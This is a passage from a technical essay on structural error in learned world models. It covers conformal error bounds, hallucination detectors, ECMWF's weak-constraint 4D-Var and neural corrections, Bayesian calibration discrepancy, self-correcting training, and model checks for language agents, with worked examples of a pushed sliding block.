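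A plan also depends on predictions at many steps. If a 95% interval holds independently at each of 20 steps, the chance that it holds at all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the steps are not independent, the chance may be higher, but it could also be zero, because 20 failure risks of 5% add up to 100% when no two failures occur in the same rollout. A better method is to record the largest error in each of 99 past 20-step rollouts and use the 95th smallest of these values as the error bound at every step. The resulting interval covers a whole new rollout with probability at least 95% if the rollouts are exchangeable.

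Singh tried a similar correction by rescaling the disagreement separately for each forecast length. With nine episodes for fitting and a tenth for testing, about 68% of the released model's errors fell within one standard deviation, as they should. At 100 steps, only 84% fell within two standard deviations, short of the 95% target. For episodes that a model had never seen, the correction met its target in 72 of 180 checks. Singh doesn't claim a conformal guarantee, and nine episodes could not support one at 95%, because the largest of nine past errors is guaranteed to cover a new one only 90% of the time.

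Planning breaks exchangeability because the planner doesn't pick its next case at random. An error bound calculated from gentle pushes does not apply to a hard push the planner chooses. The problem remains even if all the candidate plans resemble the old cases. Among 256 plans, about 13 will have errors outside a 95% interval, and the planner is more likely to choose one of those if the error makes the plan look good. Collecting new errors under the new policy restores the guarantee for that policy, but it no longer holds once the agent uses the new data to change its policy again.

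Several repairs replace exchangeability with another assumption:

- Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to past cases that the new policy is likely to meet. It requires the ratio between the new and old frequencies, so it fails where the data have no coverage.
- If the probability of any event differs by at most d between old and new cases, a 95% interval still holds with a probability of at least 95% minus d. Someone has to supply d, and a planner that is free to choose any action can make it as large as 1.
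- Adaptive methods widen the interval after each miss and narrow it after each success. They can keep the long-run share of misses near 5% even when conditions change, but the agent has to observe its misses and survive them.

### Can a model's failures be flagged in advance?

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warning signs of hallucinations, which they define as predictions that look plausible but depart from the true dynamics. They trained a video-generating model with 350 million parameters, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks and identified three kinds of failure. The model may represent the scene incorrectly before it predicts anything, as when it replaces the walls of a new maze with walls from training. It may ignore the agent's action. The rollout may also include an impossible event, such as a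 ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

They developed three signals that do not require the true outcome:

- how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes that image again
- how much the prediction moves during the last stages of its calculation
- how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise

Fast scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the usual amount of motion. On about 9,000 unseen clips, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality. The clips came from the training tasks, so this test does not show how well the signals rank errors in new tasks.

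Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is inherently a problem of data coverage. Their best evidence is that changing the data reduced it. For ten new tasks, they used the first signal to choose what the agent should try and collected 50 attempts per task. After further training, the average planning score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 after training on the same amount of expert data. Training on data from random actions made the images much more accurate, but the planning score was only 0.23. Each score is based on only three attempts per task.

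These results suggest that much of the error was not structural, but they do not rule out that some of it was. The network receives at most 24 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, so it cannot use anything that left view earlier. The clips in the main test were also 24 frames long, so they could not reveal failures of this kind. Hansen and Wang note that their findings may not carry over to much larger models or to real robots.

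A correlation of this strength makes the signals useful for choosing which predictions to check, but it does not bound the errors they miss. The frictionless model would probably pass all three checks, because a block that has slid 0.8 m too far still looks normal in an image, and the model would make the same prediction every time. *MEND* (2026) describes another label-free detector that scores predicted states and locates the suspicious parts of the scene. A detector that judges only whether a predicted state looks valid would accept the misplaced block too.

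### What each bound has to assume

| Bound | Assumption that the data alone cannot establish | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio | The plan visits no state and action more than C times as often as the data do | A push harder than any on record |
| Smoothness | Outcomes change by no more than a known amount between nearby states or actions | The block tips over |
| MOPO | The estimate u is never smaller than the true error | Every model lacks friction |
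| MOReL | The detector marks a pair as known only if the model's error there is small | Every model lacks the floor type as an input |
| Robust planning | The true dynamics are in the chosen set | A carpet rougher than the range allows |
| Symmetry | The real system has the symmetry built into the model | The floor slopes |
| Conformal prediction | New cases are exchangeable with old ones, or differ by a known amount | The planner picks the plan with the most overrated score |

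Engineers can sometimes justify such assumptions for a physical system. The materials of a block and a floor limit the friction between them, and a motor limits how hard an arm can push. The assumptions are harder to justify for agents that work with software, because similar actions may not have similar effects. For example, changing one character in a command can make it delete a different file.

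## Can structural error be corrected?

Engineers who cannot justify the assumptions behind an error bound can still try to reduce the error. Weather forecasters have tried two kinds of correction. One changes the model's structure by adding a term, an input or a second model. The other only refits the parameters, which can move structural error to states where it does less harm but cannot remove it.

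### Random terms for missing processes

Two cells of a weather model's grid can have the same average temperature and humidity but different clouds. A fixed formula for the effect of clouds gives both cells the same result. Forecasters therefore often add a *stochastic term*, a random amount that stands in for processes the grid cannot represent. This changes the model's structure, because the model now predicts a range of outcomes from a single starting state.

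Such a term would have helped the fish-pond forecaster, whose ensemble members made nearly the same wrong forecast, because random changes of about 0.005 a week would have spread their forecasts out. It would help less with the sliding block. Random changes that average to zero would widen the frictionless model's range of predictions, but on average it would still predict that the block never slows down.

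The forecaster also has to assume how long each random error lasts. Carrassi, Vannitsem and Nicolis (2008), in *Model error and sequential data assimilation. A deterministic formulation*, compared two assumptions in a Kalman filter. Error variance grows in proportion to time if errors are independent from one moment to the next, and with the square of time if they persist. On a small chaotic system, the filter was substantially more accurate with the assumption of persistent errors. The model in this test had the right equations but wrong parameter values, so its error was not structural, though the error from a missing force could persist in the same way.

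Widening the ensemble of initial states can partly compensate for structural error. Machete and Moroz (2012), in *Initial Distribution Spread*, propose choosing the spread that gives the best-scoring forecasts, even if it does not match the real uncertainty about the present state. This can improve the forecasts, but a good score does not show whether the extra spread represents initial-state error or structural error.

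### Estimating the state and the model error together

ECMWF produces its analyses with a method called 4D-Var, which looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits 12 hours of observations. The *strong-constraint* version assumes that the model is perfect. In June 2020, ECMWF introduced a *weak-constraint* version, which allows for a model error w at each step:

xₖ = M(xₖ₋₁) + w

Here M is the model's forecast over one step. For a single variable, the method chooses the starting state x₀ and the error w that minimise

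(x₀ − b)²/B + w²/Q + Σₖ (yₖ − xₖ)²/R

where b is the previous forecast of the starting state and the yₖ are observations. B, Q and R are the expected squared errors of that forecast, the model and the observations. If Q is small, the method explains a mismatch mainly by changing the starting state. If Q is large, it blames the model.

The block example shows how easily the method can confuse an error in the starting speed with an unmodelled slowdown. The frictionless model starts at 1 m/s and predicts a position of 1 m after one second, but a precise sensor reads 0.95 m. If the forecaster expects errors of about 0.05 m/s in the starting speed and unmodelled slowdowns of about 0.1 m/s every second, the method attributes half the mismatch to each, giving a starting speed of 0.975 m/s and a slowdown of 0.05 m/s every second. If the forecaster expects slowdowns of only 0.02 m/s every second,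 the method attributes 96% of the mismatch to the starting speed. Both results fit the observation even though they are wrong.

A second reading, taken after two seconds, shows the block at 1.80 m, and only a starting speed of 1 m/s with a slowdown of 0.1 m/s every second fits both positions. Finding these values takes many more readings when the sensors are noisy or the model error changes over time. The choice of Q therefore matters a great deal in practice. In *Estimating Model Error Covariances with Artificial Neural Networks*, Bonavita and Laloyaux (2022) describe how to estimate Q as an open question, and they explored using neural networks to generate samples of the model error from which to calculate it.

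### Networks that learn the correction

A neural network can also learn how the model error depends on the state of the atmosphere, so that forecasters can correct the model during a forecast. In *Online model error correction with neural networks*, Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues (2024) trained one on *analysis increments*, the differences between each analysis and the forecast that preceded it, from nearly four years of ECMWF's operations. The network handles each vertical column of air separately because the team expected most of the error to come from the formulas for processes such as clouds, and those formulas also generally work column by column.

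Farchi and colleagues then added the network's output to the physics-based model and continued training the network inside 4D-Var, which adjusted it and the starting state together. An earlier paper, *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (2022), had found that this joint estimation is possible if the equivalents of B and Q are properly tuned. Adding the network changes the model's structure, while the later training only refits the network's parameters. They reported lower forecast errors in many conditions after each stage.

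In October 2026, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Batched NN 4D-Var*. They scored corrected models on 183 forecasts from 2025, a year outside the training data. A network trained only on increments reduced forecast errors by up to about 4%, and the gain peaked after one or two days and then faded. The reduction is modest for a design that had explained about 25% of the variance in the temperature increments in earlier work.

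The main reason, according to the paper, is that an increment measures the error accumulated over a 12-hour window, while the model needs a correction at every time step. The team divided each increment evenly among the steps, which assumes that errors grow at a constant rate. The frictionless forecast puts the block 0.8 m too far along after four seconds. Dividing that error evenly gives a correction of 0.2 m for each second, but the error in the first second is only 0.05 m.

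Training the network inside the running model avoids this problem. The team first worked through 2024 in chronological order with 48-hour windows, and errors in the height of the 500-millibar surface fell by more than 10% for up to three days ahead. But those forecasts started three hours into each window, so the network had already adjusted to observations from the following 45 hours. On the 2025 forecasts, the corrected model became steadily worse as training went on. The same happened in two other sequential experiments, including one with the original joint method, so the gains reported in 2024 may not carry over to new years.

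Farchi and colleagues argue that model error varies with the season and the weather pattern, which makes it hard to learn a general correction from windows in strict order. They instead picked windows at random and averaged the network updates from eight at a time. Accuracy on the 2025 forecasts then improved as training progressed. The wind's kinetic energy was almost identical in the corrected and uncorrected forecasts, so the model had not gained accuracy by smoothing out the weather.

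The new method fixes the starting state at ECMWF's existing analysis and adjusts only the network, to keep the two errors apart. This removes the need to balance B against the uncertainty in the network, but the network may now learn to compensate for errors in the analysis. Random errors should mostly average out over many windows, but a systematic error would remain, and training could adjust the network to correct for it as if it were an error in the dynamics.

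The correction also made forecasts worse in the tropics, so the team switched it off between 30°S and 30°N. They suspect that the network needs humidity as an input, needs data from neighbouring columns, or should update more often than every three hours. Leaving out humidity or neighbouring columns would be a structural error in the correction itself.

### Parameters and discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a general statistical form for correcting a model. In simplified form it is

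observation = model(θ) + discrepancy + noise

The *discrepancy* is the difference between reality and the model at its best parameter values, and it can vary with the conditions. Statisticians usually model it with a Gaussian process, a flexible way to fit smooth curves. Adding this term changes the model's structure, but it also creates a new version of the problem in 4D-Var, because the data may not determine how much of a mismatch to assign to θ and how much to the discrepancy.

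Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) demonstrate this in *Learning about Physical Parameters* with a simple machine that turns effort x into work. The model ignores friction and predicts θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency without friction. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x/(1 + x/20), so the true θ is 0.65. The data cover efforts up to 4.

If the modeller ignores the discrepancy, the best-fitting θ is about 0.57, and more data only makes the modeller more confident in this wrong value. A flexible discrepancy term makes predictions accurate within the range of the data, but it does not recover θ, because the discrepancy can offset any change in θ. An efficiency of 0.57 with a small discrepancy fits exactly as well as 0.65 with a larger one. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only after adding realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy,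 for example that friction has almost no effect when the effort is very small.

Extrapolation is harder still. At an effort of 6, the machine produces 3.0 units of work. A typical Gaussian-process discrepancy fades to zero far from the data, so the prediction reverts to that of the uncorrected model. With θ = 0.57 that model predicts 3.4, and with the true value of 0.65 it predicts 3.9. Finding the right parameter therefore makes the prediction worse once the correction has faded. Engineers could do better if they knew how friction grows with effort, but they cannot learn this from observations at low effort.

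A planner faces the same risk when it tries an action outside its data. It also needs the correction within each time step, as in the ECMWF model, so that the next prediction starts from a corrected state. Adding a discrepancy term only to the final output would not correct the errors inside the rollout.

### Training on the model's own rollouts

Training can make a learned model's rollouts more accurate without changing the model's structure. Talvitie proposed one such method, *hallucinated replay*, in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014), and Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell developed a similar one in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (2015). The trainer runs the model from a recorded state, pairs each predicted state with the recorded state from the next time step, and adds these pairs to the training data, so the model learns to bring its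 rollout back towards the recorded path.

Suppose the block's true speeds at one-second intervals are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 m/s, and the model wrongly predicts 1.0 m/s after the first second. The method adds a training example in which a speed of 1.0 m/s leads to 0.8 m/s. Learning this example will improve the model's second prediction in that rollout. But a real block moving at 1.0 m/s slows to 0.9 m/s, so the example contradicts the dynamics and can increase the model's one-step error.

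A model can learn to correct its own errors by training on its predicted states, with the recorded next states as targets. This can be worthwhile when no model in the class is accurate, even if it reduces one-step accuracy. In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Talvitie proved that a model's ability to correct itself in this way is more tightly linked to planning performance than its one-step error is. The resulting algorithm has a guarantee for deterministic environments that holds even with a limited model class. The recorded actions must also match those in the rollout. If the policy would push harder in the predicted state than it did in the real one, the recorded next state is the wrong target.

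This method only refits parameters, so it would not help a frictionless model with no adjustable parameter. It also cannot show what would happen under actions that nobody has tried.

### Collecting data with the current planner

Ross and Bagnell collect new data from the states the planner's policy visits. Their method fits a model, plans with it and runs the resulting policy in the real system. Half of the new transitions come from this policy, and half from a fixed source of exploration data, such as an expert's demonstrations. The method then refits the model to all the data so far and repeats the process.

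With a single batch of data, their bound on the extra cost contained the factor ½(c₁ + c₂), where c₁ is large if the learned policy goes where data are rare. The repeated method has the bound

extra cost ≤ planning error + c₂ × H × (modelling error + regret)

The *regret* is how much worse the successive models predicted, on average, than the best single model in the class would have done on all the data. It approaches zero over many rounds if the fitting method is suitable. The factor c₁ no longer appears because the data now include the states that the learned policies visit. If c₁ is 1,000 and c₂ is 2, the multiplier falls from 501 to 2.

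The guarantee holds even if the true dynamics lie outside the model class, but the modelling error then remains. According to Ross and Bagnell, either the method finds a good policy or no model in the class fits the combined data well. In the second case, the designers need a better class. The method only refits parameters, but its failure can show that the structure has to change.

In one version of a simulated helicopter hovering task, the controls took effect one step late, and the state did not include the delayed command. The linear model could not represent this delay with any parameters, so its error was partly structural. The repeated method still clearly outperformed the single-batch method with each of three sources of exploration data, and eventually outperformed the expert controller. An older method that used the expert's data only in the first round improved at first and then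 plateaued.

A small example shows why the exploration data matter. Suppose an arm can push a block to an initial speed of 1 m/s or 0.5 m/s. It earns one point for each m/s of the block's speed a second later, and the penalty for the hard push is 0.42 points larger. The true speeds a second later are 0.9 and 0.4 m/s, so the hard push is better by 0.08 points. The model predicts the later speed as k times the initial speed.

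If the arm has data only from gentle pushes, k is 0.8. The model predicts speeds of 0.8 m/s for a hard push and 0.4 m/s for a gentle one, and the difference of 0.4 is too small to outweigh the extra penalty on the hard push. The arm therefore keeps pushing gently, and every new observation confirms k = 0.8. If half of the data come from hard pushes, k is 0.88 and the predicted difference is 0.44, which is enough for the arm to switch to the hard push, the better choice. The model still predicts the wrong speed for both pushes, but it now ranks them correctly.

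### A second model for language agents

Another option for language agents is to have a separate model check the agent's predictions. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, do this for tasks with linked steps. Before each action, the language model and a small trained network both predict which steps will change status. If their predictions overlap too little, the agent has to revise its prediction or choose another action. This adds structure to the system without changing the language model's parameters.

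In tests with simulated agents, the check raised the success rate to 83.8%, compared with 66.8% for an agent that replanned without it. The results of each correction were also simulated, based on measurements of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. Part of the gain therefore depends on how well the simulator matches a real agent. When Song and Cai ran GPT-4o-mini itself on all four sets of tasks, the share of wrong predicted statuses fell from 17.6% to 3.5%, but the agent completed every task with or without the check. Another table in the paper gives success rates of 75.5% and 79.5% for live runs on one of those sets, so the effect on real success is unclear.

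The network was trained on true transitions, which a designer may not have. Song and Cai warn that the method may not generalise if its predictions are systematically biased. The check also cannot detect a mistake that both models share. If both wrongly predict that a locked door will open, the check finds no disagreement and the agent still tries to go through the door.

In *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, Song and Cai (2027) present ReCore, a method for repairing a plan after it has failed. ReCore represents the failed run as a graph of decisions and their links. The largest visible error may be only a consequence of an earlier one, so ReCore looks for a small connected group of decisions whose repair would most reduce the growth of errors through the graph. It then gives only that group to a language model.

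On artificial graphs with about 26 decisions, ReCore selected about eight. GPT-4o-mini found the original mistake 50% of the time when given only the selected decisions, compared with 24% when given the whole graph. Repairing the selected decisions also left far less error after 32 further steps than repairing only the largest error. That comparison favours ReCore, because the test spreads errors with the same kind of equation that ReCore uses to select decisions. In 30 recorded failures from another benchmark, where no error sizes were available, ReCore's selection contained the decisive mistake 80% of the time.

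ReCore changes neither the structure nor the parameters of the model that made the mistake. If an agent's model wrongly predicts that a command will leave a file intact, ReCore's repair may save the current task, but the agent can make the same wrong prediction in a later task.

### Does a correction hold under the next policy?

Correcting a model changes its predictions, so the planner may choose a different policy. That policy may reach states that the data used for the correction does not cover. Whether repeated correction eventually works depends partly on whether the task stays the same.

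Suppose the arm has to push the block so that it is moving at 0.6 m/s one second later, which requires an initial speed of 0.7 m/s. The arm again uses the model with a single k, and after each push it refits k to that push alone.

| Push | k before the push | Initial speed | Speed one second later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.667 m/s | 0.567 m/s |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.706 m/s | 0.606 m/s |
| 3 | 0.858 | 0.699 m/s | 0.599 m/s |

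After three pushes, the arm brings the block to almost exactly the target speed, although its equation is still wrong. The planner has not exploited a new error, because each correction applies close to the next push. But if the target then changes to 0.3 m/s, the arm pushes the block to 0.35 m/s, and this 0.05 m/s miss is larger than its first. A model with a friction term would hit both targets after only one accurate observation.

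Repeated refitting worked on the helicopter's fixed task despite the missing command, while new policies trained inside the frozen models in Lu and colleagues' Pong experiments did poorly. These results fit the first and second parts of this example, respectively. Neither result settles the dispute, because the helicopter's task never changed and the Pong experiments did not separate structural error from estimation error.

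*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls for continual adaptation, but in the ECMWF experiments the network that adapted to the weather through 2024 became less accurate on the following year. Forecasts do not change the weather, so the loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to a planner steering the system towards states where the model is wrong.

A direct test would need a simulator whose dynamics the researchers know. Three copies of an agent would start with the same structural error, a missing variable, and receive the same amount of new data in each round. One would refit its parameters, another would add a general-purpose network as a correction, and the third would receive the missing variable. After each round, the researchers would freeze the model, let the planner choose a new policy, and measure the model's error under that policy before any further training.

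Testing whether structural error can be corrected would also require a comparison policy that is as far from the training data as the planner's policy but was chosen without the model. If the error were equally large under both policies, the cause would be ordinary distribution shift. If it were larger under the planner's policy, and the model overestimated that policy's results, the planner would be selecting for the model's mistakes. If this error shrank over many rounds of correction, the corrections would be carrying over from one round to the next. If it returned at full size after every correction, the planner would be moving to new errors each time. Changing the goal halfway through would test whether the corrections work beyond one task.

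### When real trials are dangerous

Data from the current policy are valuable because that policy may go where the model is wrong, but this also makes them dangerous to collect. In the version of Ross and Bagnell's method that their proof covers, each run of the current policy stops at random and contributes only its last transition. With γ = 0.99, each transition kept takes about 100 real steps on average. In their simulated helicopter experiment, they ended a training run whenever the helicopter strayed so far from hovering that it would need to recover. Straying that far does no harm in a simulator, but a real helicopter might crash.

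Checking a corrected policy also takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes an accident in fewer than 1 in 1,000 independent trials, engineers need about 3,000 trials without an accident. If a new correction changes the policy, they need another 3,000 unless they can justify carrying over the earlier results.

A safer option is to run the corrected model alongside an existing controller and compare its predictions with what happens, without letting it choose actions. This works for weather models because forecasts don't affect the weather. For a robot, it tests the model only in the states that the existing controller visits. Expert demonstrations can add data from other useful states at less risk, and they reduce c₂ if they resemble what a good policy would do. But the learned policy may still take actions the expert never took, and the first real evidence about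 those actions will come from trying them.
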